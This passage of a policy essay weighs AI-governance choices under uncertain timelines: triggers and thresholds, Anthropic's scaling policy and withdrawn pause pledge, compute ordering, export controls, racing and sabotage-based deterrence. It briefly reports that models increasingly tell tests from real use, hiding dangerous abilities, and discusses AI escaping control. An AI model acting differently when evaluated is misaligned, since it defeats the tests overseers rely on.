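In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make a well-known case for measures that don't depend on a forecast. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and reject policies that assume superintelligence is near. Since they also accept that they might be wrong, they recommend *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. Many of the defences lie outside the AI system. If AI makes hacking easier, for example, governments can help people who run important software to find and fix its faults sooner. Governments can also protect employees who reveal dangers and require companies to report accidents.

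One argument against restricting powerful AI to a few heavily guarded companies is that those companies would be single points of failure, and the rest of society would get less practice at defending itself. On this view, some precautions against superintelligence make society more fragile if AI progresses more slowly, so a government cannot make its policy robust just by adopting every precaution.

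Sarma and colleagues reach a similar list from a more neutral starting point. It includes the technical staff and testing capacity that make early preparation worthwhile, along with ways to track progress and forums for talking to other countries. They point out that because these are investments in institutions, they would keep their value even if a quite different kind of AI replaced today's. They want officials to say when a policy does depend on a timeline, as strict near-term safety rules do, and to revisit it.

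The objection is that measures acceptable in every future may be too weak for the most dangerous one. Resilience depends largely on learning from small failures before large ones occur, and that takes time. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in a few months, there might be no small failures to learn from.

Suppose that in half of the rapid cases progress is so fast that the partial measure prevents nothing, while the full action still works. The partial measure then costs 112 in those cases, and its greatest regret rises from 12 to 82, so the full action becomes the minimax choice. At a 68% chance of rapid progress, the partial measure now costs 56 on average, compared with 30 for the full action.

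Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that the full action is just as likely to fail at that speed and would do more damage if progress is slow. That is a fair challenge to the table's assumption that a strong measure works, but it doesn't make the weak one sufficient. Resilience is worth building because its break-even probability is close to zero, but a government that has built it still has to decide when it would do something stronger.

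### Setting a trigger

A *trigger* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that sets off a prepared decision. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, they say, planners would have to revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away.

A working trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, someone with the authority to declare that the event has happened, a response that already exists, and enough time left for that response to work. The table fills in these parts for RAND's two examples. The thresholds are RAND's, with some added precision, and the other entries show one way a government might complete the triggers.

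| | Long software projects | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Length of project that AI completes alone, on tests its developers have not seen | Share of research work that AI leads, from company records |
| Threshold | 80 hours of skilled work, at 80% success | More than 50% at any leading company |
| Who decides | The head of the testing team, within a month | A minister, after outside evaluators check the records |
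| Prepared action | Review every plan that assumes late arrival | Impose security and monitoring rules that lawyers have already drafted |
| Lead time | About 17 months before AI manages a working year, if time horizons grow tenfold a year | Unknown, perhaps a few months |

The threshold for acting should depend on how much lead time officials need. Suppose they think the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours). They need three months to measure AI's abilities, three to decide and twelve to carry out the action, so they need a threshold that AI will reach eighteen months before the danger begins. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, they will grow about 32-fold in eighteen months, and the threshold has to be about 63 hours. If time horizons double every seven months, they will grow only about sixfold, and the threshold can be about 340 hours.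 If officials choose 340 hours and the faster trend holds, they will have about nine months to respond instead of the eighteen they need.

Preparation allows a later trigger. If a draft law and trained inspectors cut the twelve months to six, the threshold on the faster trend rises from 63 hours to 200. A later trigger rests on more evidence, so there should be fewer false alarms.

The right indicator to act on depends on the action's purpose. According to Sarma and colleagues, security measures should follow the first demonstration of a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can follow changes in employment and wages, which officials can observe directly. But the government must prepare that help beforehand, because better unemployment insurance and retraining take years to legislate. Sarma and colleagues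 would not tie support for research to any indicator, because stopping and restarting it wastes money.

Experts disagree about how automatic the response should be. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies set "if-then" rules that would automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension of a system. Nobody has tried the full scheme. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires". They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers designed to last for years, and that no single one of these events changed policy much. They would instead use indicators to prompt a fresh assessment.

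Automatic rules and case-by-case decisions both have merit, and the choice probably depends on how disruptive the action is. An automatic rule suits a small, easily reversed step such as an extra review, where a false alarm wastes a few weeks. Few governments would let a test score halt an industry without a further decision, and a rule that nobody believes will be followed gives no protection.

### How triggers fail

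RAND's two examples are already hard to apply. The Mythos model's three-hour result in May 2026 fell far short of several weeks. A month later, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) said that AI agents could complete certain tasks that take people weeks. Whether AI has passed the "multiweek" threshold depends on whether completing a few suitable projects is enough.

The research trigger is even more ambiguous. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic rates how automated each part of its AI research is. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction with a person overseeing it. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none. The share that counts as "substantially automated" could therefore be more than 90%, 26% or zero, depending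 on which level of automation the term refers to.

The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will pass 50% in about February 2027. If it follows the S-shaped curve common when people adopt a new technology, it passed 50% around October 2026. Both projections are reasonable, and a government whose latest figure was from August could not tell whether the share had already passed 50%.

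The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls the general problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A trigger is meant to avoid this dilemma by having officials agree on a response early and carry it out only when the evidence comes, but it works only if the evidence comes in time.

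Anthropic's experience suggests that noticing an acceleration as it happens is difficult even for the company that holds the data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. METR's view that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's threshold for automated research did not come out until 5 November. Over that gap of almost four months, research moving at twice its old pace would make almost eight months of progress at the old rate.

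Some studies are too slow to be useful as triggers. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

To avoid acting too late, Anthropic's policy counts expectations as well as observations. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way for the company to meet the threshold is to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that AI plausibly caused. The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Counting expectations is a sensible way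 to gain time, but it brings back the forecast that the trigger was meant to replace. As Zinner notes, the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't judge the forecast.

**Hidden abilities.** The public can only test products that are on sale, and The Indian Express reports that the unreleased models behind Anthropic's speed-up finished training between July and October. Testing before release doesn't fully solve this. Bengio and colleagues find that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to keep standardized records of how much of their research AI does, which they could later share with regulators. They admit that no company has much reason to go first, since the records might help competitors or attract regulation.

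A threshold that looks precise on paper can be open to argument once AI gets near it. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. It introduced the stricter safeguards anyway. It also admitted that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

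The research threshold caused similar confusion in November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not. On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model had not met the threshold either. The next day, Anthropic reported in its filing that the company had. These judgments are compatible because they concern different models and dates, but a government with a law tied to the threshold would have struggled to know whether the law applied. Anthropic added in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications", although its policy already listed planned responses, including central records of all critical AI development.

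The people responsible for a rule sometimes change it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy did include thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of that level.

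**Withdrawn commitments.** Anthropic's first policy also included a much more burdensome commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans it would follow regardless of its competitors, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

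Anthropic's reasons were that thresholds were ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards it would have needed. A RAND study had found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. The policy keeps some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

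The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company might prevent very little. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have made the same argument then, so the reversal is hard to explain by new information alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

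The same policy also had a success. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about weapons, and it credits the policy with making it develop them. The company could afford those safeguards and knew how to build them, but it withdrew its commitment to a pause, which would have cost far more and depended on other companies. Anyone relying on a trigger should therefore ask whether the person responsible for acting on it will still be willing to bear the expense when the trigger is met.

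One remedy is to give the decision to someone else. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. An outside body with access to the company's records could check the date and judge the safety work. It would have its own bias, because it would be blamed for a missed warning and lose little from a false alarm. In the example where the action breaks even at 30% and the probability is also 30%, an extra percentage point of missed warnings does exactly as much harm as an extra point of false alarms. Moving the decision from a company to a regulator therefore helps only if the regulator's errors are smaller overall, which could be tested by publishing each ruling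 with its reasons and checking it later.

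## Buying computing capacity ahead of demand

An AI company can't wait for a trigger before ordering computing capacity, because the capacity takes too long to arrive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, says Google's current capacity is the result of decisions made in 2024, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. Google now gives up some revenue from its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies, so that its own researchers have enough capacity. Pichai expects it to be "incredibly difficult" to find more for customers in 2027.

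### How much to order

Shops face the same problem when they buy stock before knowing how much they will sell. Economists' standard rule for it is called the *newsvendor* rule, after a newspaper seller who has to decide how many of the day's papers to buy.

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 60 a year and brings in 100 if customers use it. The company misses out on 40 in profit for each unit it is short and loses 60 for each unit left over. Another unit is worth ordering if the chance that customers will need it is above 60%, since at 60% the expected profit (40 × 0.6) equals the expected loss (60 × 0.4). The company should therefore keep ordering until there is a 40% chance that demand will fall below the order. In general, the right percentile of the demand forecast is the profit missed per unit short, divided by the sum of that profit and the loss per unit left over.

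Here the best order is the 40th percentile of forecast demand, which is below the median. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 300 units, the median is 200 and the best order is 180. A company that follows this rule will run short 60% of the time, so Google's present shortage doesn't prove that it ordered too little in 2024.

The answer depends heavily on what a spare unit is worth and what a shortage costs.

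| Situation | Margin lost per unit short | Loss per unit left over | Percentile to buy up to | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity is worthless | 40 | 60 | 40th | 180 |
| Spare capacity earns 45 in another use | 40 | 15 | 73rd | 245 |
| Customers who can't get capacity leave for good, which costs a further 50 | 90 | 60 | 60th | 220 |

Alphabet and Meta both argue that they could use spare capacity. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked Pichai whether the industry was about to build too much. He answered that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", because the equipment lasts a long time and the rest of the business could use it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors in October 2025 that Meta was building early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases" (Meta, 2025). He said that if superintelligence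 took longer, Meta would use the extra computers to improve its existing business, and at worst would build more slowly until it needed more capacity.

So far, spare capacity has been easy to sell. ARPU's *Megawatts for Rent* reports that SpaceX rents out its Memphis data centre to Google and Anthropic for nearly $1 billion a month. In the summer of 2026, Meta told investors that it had more AI capacity than it could use and would sell the surplus, and its shares rose almost 9%, as Morin (2026) noted in *Issue #22* of the newsletter The Paranoidist. By October, Meta was short of capacity again. It had not launched its new assistant, Muse, worldwide, partly because Muse needed so much computing power, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026).

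These surpluses sold well because other companies were short of capacity. If demand fell short of forecasts everywhere, every company would have computers to rent out at once, and rents would fall just when they needed the income. Competition makes this more likely, because if five companies each build for a 30% share of the market, together they have built for 150% of it. Spare capacity may also be the wrong kind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic, which has usually had more demand than capacity, warns that it may end up with leased equipment that doesn't suit its needs. The paper adds that this could happen to computers built for training once training ends.

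Some of the harm from running short of capacity also comes from competition. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) predicts that a company without enough capacity will offer a slower or less reliable service and lose users to its rivals. This hurts the company, but the users still get their AI from someone else.

### When a mistake would bankrupt the company

Amodei's description of the business seems to support large orders. In a simplified example he gave Patel, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half for research, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Each dollar spent on serving capacity brings in three, so the company loses two dollars of profit for each dollar it underbuys and at most one for each dollar it overbuys. Under the newsvendor rule, it would buy enough to meet demand up to the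 67th percentile (2/3) of its forecast. Researchers can also use any spare capacity. If customers wanted only $100 billion of service, the company would break even and have about $17 billion more computing for research.

Amodei nevertheless orders less than his own hunch about growth would suggest. The newsvendor rule gives the best average result over many orders, but a company that goes bankrupt on one order can't make up the loss on later ones. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt", he told Patel. He would also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late or revenue grew fivefold a year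 instead of tenfold.

The $800 billion case is harsher than his simplified example, in which $1 trillion of revenue needs only about $670 billion of computing, a bill that $800 billion of revenue would cover. The slower-growth case is much more convincing, because fivefold growth would give revenue of $250 billion, far below either bill, and he assumed the company would have to keep paying for five years.

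He gave about a 50% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three, and at least a 95% chance that it would arrive within ten. His main doubt was how long customers would take to pay for it. He thought trillions in revenue might follow after one year, two, or conceivably five. A company could therefore forecast the milestone exactly and still go bankrupt by ordering computing capacity too early.

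Patel objected that such an AI would justify spending trillions of dollars on computing even if existing companies were slow to adopt it, since it could start its own companies or improve AI further. He thought Amodei's orders would suit someone who expected trillions in revenue to be ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying it was hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions before 2030. Patel's argument is a good reason to think that a bigger order would earn more on average. But a higher average return doesn't help a company that can't survive the bad case. A company that took a 10% risk of bankruptcy with each yearly order would have only a 59% chance of surviving five of them.

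A company can allow for this by ordering the smaller of two quantities, the one given by the newsvendor rule and the largest order it could pay for in the worst case it takes seriously. In the table's example, an order of 220 units costs 13,200, and if demand is only 100 units, revenue is 10,000, so the company needs 3,200 in savings or credit to survive. A company with only 800 can't safely order more than 180 units, however much it fears losing customers. Ordering in stages, with land and power first and chips later, can raise that limit.

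Two companies with the same forecast can sensibly place different orders if one has more money to cover a mistake. Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. It could survive a mistake that would have put Anthropic out of business at the start of the year.

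### Zuckerberg's comparison

In September 2025 Zuckerberg told an interviewer that wasting "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, he said, the company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history (Smith 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*).

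Whether he is right depends on the probability of early arrival and the cost of being late. If the waste would be $200 billion and early arrival has a 20% chance, building early is the better bet only if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion (200 × 0.8/0.2). At 65%, the figure falls to about $108 billion. The 20% to 65% range was for the chance that AI would be doing nearly all the research at some company by the end of 2031. Superintelligence by 2028 is less likely than that, so the loss from being late would have to be larger.

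Zuckerberg gave no such figures. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, made a similar argument in October 2026, when she said of investment in general that "by the time you need it, it's too late" (quoted in Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). That is a good reason to order ahead, but a company can't use it to decide how much to order.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

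By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. The count includes some unrelated items, such as Meta's consumer devices, and leaves out existing leases and debts. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years, far longer than any chip stays competitive.

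Alphabet's share of these commitments is $1.08 trillion, with payments extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is about eight times what it had committed a year earlier. At the third quarter's rate, its business would take more than six years to generate that much cash.

The companies can no longer pay for all this from current income. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet's *free cash flow*, the cash left after paying for buildings and equipment, was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had also been negative the previous quarter, for the first time in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company. Meta's has turned negative too, and Oracle doesn't expect to return to positive free cash flow until 2028. Alphabet's savings would cover shortfalls at the third-quarter rate for about seven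 years, but it plans to spend significantly more in 2027. Google was spending $13 billion a quarter in 2024, when Pichai said it could work through any overinvestment, and it now spends $51.4 billion.

In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI companies' financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also found limited spillovers to other markets so far, even though fears about AI had helped push major share indices down by 4–6% in three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

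### Who pays if growth is merely good

These investments can lose money even if demand keeps growing. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares planned capacity, which grows about 2.6-fold by 2029, with growth in the use of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Because capacity is growing and each token needs about 30% less work from the chips every year, token use has to grow quickly just to keep the chips as busy as they are now.

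| Yearly growth in tokens | Growth in work for the chips over three years | Result by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | Companies use about 45% of their capacity |
| 2-fold | 2.7-fold | Demand roughly matches capacity |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4-fold | Capacity is short throughout |

In the first row, people use more than three times as many tokens in 2029 as in 2026, yet more than half the capacity is idle. Token use is currently growing much faster than any of these rates. Alphabet reports that the traffic other companies' software sends to its models has more than quadrupled in a year. But demand has to keep growing for years to fill the planned capacity, while the reductions in work per token are permanent.

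Shareholders would lose first. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in its third quarter, and its stock fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day it reported that quarter's results. Meta plans to issue non-voting shares, partly to raise money, and their buyers would share the losses without any say in the spending.

Borrowing can make a company willing to take more risk, because lenders bear part of the potential loss. Suppose an investment has a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of losing 100. On average it loses 20. If shareholders put in only 50 and lenders bear the rest of any loss, the shareholders gain 10 on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50) and may want to go ahead. Lenders who saw the risk clearly would charge enough interest to make the investment unattractive, which is why the Bank's complaint about opaque financing matters. Some private lenders have already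 become choosier about data-centre deals, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

Suppliers could lose in several ways at once. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips, owns stakes in many of the companies that buy them and guarantees some of their obligations. A slowdown would cut its sales and lower the value of its stakes, and it might have to cover the obligations it guaranteed.

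If a utility builds power stations and lines for a data centre that then uses much less power than planned, it may try to recover the cost through other customers' bills, unless its contract makes the data centre pay anyway. The wider public could also suffer if AI shares fell sharply. In July the Bank of England estimated that such a fall could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

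### Whether the spending is evidence

Companies' decision to commit $3 trillion may reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. They see unreleased models and customers' orders before anyone else, and RAND's researchers rated capital investment highly as a signal of AI progress.

The size of an order depends on costs as well as beliefs. A company that loses $90 for each unit it is short and $10 for each unit left over should buy up to the 90th percentile of its demand forecast, even though it sees only a 10% chance of needing that much. A company that fears bankruptcy may order less than it expects to need. An outsider who doesn't know these costs can't infer a company's forecast from its order.

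Zuckerberg's account of Meta's decision is a more direct reason for doubt. On a podcast in October 2026, he recalled asking Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, whether he was sure that spending $100 billion or $200 billion would work. Wang could offer only a "vibe report", and the finance chief repeatedly warned that failure would be enormously expensive, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. Meta has since released a much stronger model, so the investment may pay off, but Meta spent the money before it had that evidence.

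Companies also have reasons to keep spending after their confidence weakens. Much of their share price rests on expected AI profits, and The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* argues that investors would take a cut in spending as a sign that the company no longer expected those profits. Some of the demand is also circular, because large technology companies invest in AI start-ups that spend the money on those companies' cloud services. The resulting revenue helps to justify more data centres. Nvidia has backed nearly one in three of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are worth over $1 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX*.

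Payments from customers with money of their own are better evidence. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* notes that forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue have consistently been too low. This is evidence that people find AI useful, but AI could be useful and still take much longer to automate research. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the big companies are spending on the premise that tools like ChatGPT are becoming more important at work and at home. Only the part of the spending that needs superintelligence within a few years to be worthwhile, as in Zuckerberg's comparison, depends on rapid progress.

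The computers still matter to a forecast, because more computing power allows more experiments and larger models, whatever the buyers believed. A forecaster should therefore count the capacity that companies will have, and give no further weight to the confidence that led them to buy it. Someone using a model that already assumes this growth, such as the AI Futures Model, should not raise its probability of rapid progress again because companies are building data centres.

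## Racing, export controls and threats against rivals

A company that orders too much computing capacity because of a forecast of rapid AI progress loses money. A government that acts against another state on the same forecast also has to deal with that state's response, which may leave both worse off than if neither had acted.

The strategies below depend on AI arriving early and on it giving the state that has it first, or has the most of it, an advantage that others can't soon match. But in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that military history suggests being able to adopt a new technology matters more than inventing it. If rapid progress has a probability between 20% and 65%, and there is, say, a 30% chance that it would give the leader a decisive advantage, the probability of both is between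 6% and about 20%.

### Chip export controls

The case for the American controls assumes that computing power decides who leads in AI, that the controls keep chips from China, and that powerful AI arrives before China can make enough good chips itself. Ord's two futures, in which powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2035, differ only on the last point. In the Forethought essay he adds that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. A China with its own chip industry would lose less from such a war, so the controls could make an invasion more tempting as well as more damaging.

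Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build a chip industry anyway. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan in 2015, long before the 2022 controls, so only the extra effort that the controls provoked counts against them. The controls also restrict exports of chipmaking machines, which slows the new industry directly.

Dividing one regret by the other shows how strong this reply is. Suppose export controls produce a benefit of 100 if powerful AI arrives before China catches up, and some harm if it arrives afterwards.

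| Assumption | Gain if AI arrives first | Harm if China catches up first | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controls caused China's whole chip effort | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| China would have made most of the effort anyway | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| The controls caused the whole effort, but leak | 50 | 100 | 67% |
| China would have made most of the effort anyway, and the controls leak | 50 | 25 | 33% |

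If China catches up in January 2033, Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast gives a 63% chance that AI matching top experts arrives before then. That is high enough to make the controls worthwhile in every row of the table except the third. Ord, who gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, would find the controls worthwhile only if the defenders are right and the controls hold.

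Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Loosening shrinks the American lead now, but Chinese companies can't count on the sales continuing, so they still have a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. A government that alternates between tightening and loosening controls may therefore incur their harms without gaining much of their benefit.

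China's catch-up date is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, planned to produce about 600,000 of its main model in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it may not export them to China. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to large-scale commercial use, though a country copying a known design should be quicker. On this evidence, China would not have plentiful advanced chips of its own before the early 2030s, and it could take much longer.

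The break-even probability for keeping the controls now is lower than it was for imposing them in 2022, because much of the harm has already happened and only the harm from continuing still counts. China has spent four years building factories that it won't close if the controls end. The lower break-even probability doesn't apply to a government considering a new restriction on something else, because even a quick repeal wouldn't undo the rival's response.

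### A crash programme

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, asked lawmakers in November 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations.

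The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state would gain much by building such systems first. The benefits might come from spreading AGI through the economy, which other states could do a little later. They think even a very fast rise to superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if the AI could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even from superintelligence.

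A rival that expected its opponent to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack first, so Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a high risk of war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the fear that justified the programme would be groundless. The programme might stay secret, but a rival could watch its power use, supply chains and researchers. Or the rival might think it could still win, which would mean the race is close.

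A close race removes one of the main arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay predicted AGI by 2027, argued that a healthy American lead would let the United States use some of its extra time to make the technology safe. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a lead long enough for that is also long enough to frighten a rival into attacking. Spies could also erase the lead by stealing the research, and a rival whose spies fail has more reason to use force.

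Winning the race might not protect democracy either, because the few people in charge of the AI system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

The argument is strong against a programme with a publicly announced aim, but it covers only rivals that are fully aware or fully unaware of superintelligence. A government might expect China to start taking superintelligence seriously in three years and want to be far ahead by then. Rendall and colleagues also think that officials who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely for now. A commercial lead built by companies selling products would alarm a rival less than a national project to dominate it, and US companies are already trying to build such a lead.

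If superintelligence takes until 2045, a crash programme to build it will have spent money and worked in secret for twenty years without reaching its goal, and it will probably have led China to start a programme of its own.

### How much depends on the rival

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with a simple game. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above about 11%. They call this a *trust dilemma*, because each state would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so.

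The result depends on the value of 2 for racing alone, which is low because a lone racer still risks war and losing control of its AI. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival wouldn't race before holding back itself. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND found that the contest between the United States and China could take this form. The two studies differ mainly in the value they assign to winning.

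Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why a state might race despite the danger. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If the chance that China will build were below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back, so its estimate of China's intentions matters most here.

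Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying behind that story comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter rules and government money. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret project, and Rendall and colleagues are arguing against a race. But they also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the United States insists that it already is, so officials could make the estimate true by acting on it.

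The break-even formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that, if progress is rapid, China has a 25% chance of reaching decisive AI first, which would be a loss of 1,000 for the United States. A crash programme that costs 20 and cuts that chance to 10% breaks even at a 13% probability of rapid progress (20/(0.15 × 1,000)). If racing also adds a 10% chance of an equally bad war or loss of control, the programme lowers the chance of disaster by only five points, and the threshold rises to 40%. If China also responds by working harder, so that its chance of winning falls only to 15%, the added risk cancels the benefit, and the programme loses 20 however likely rapid progress is.

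High confidence in rapid progress therefore can't make the programme worthwhile. Without China's response, raising the probability of rapid progress from 65% to 95% would add 15 to the programme's average benefit. But the response reduces that benefit by about 33 at 65% and 48 at 95%, so the increase in the loss roughly cancels the gain. A government deciding whether to race would learn more from studying how China reacts to American policy than from another study of when AGI will arrive.

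### Threatening a rival's projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They oppose a national race and expect a form of deterrence they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Each state would be ready to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner dominance or to escape control. It would most likely use cyberattacks, and in the extreme it would attack data centres. Because every state would know this, none would attempt such a project.

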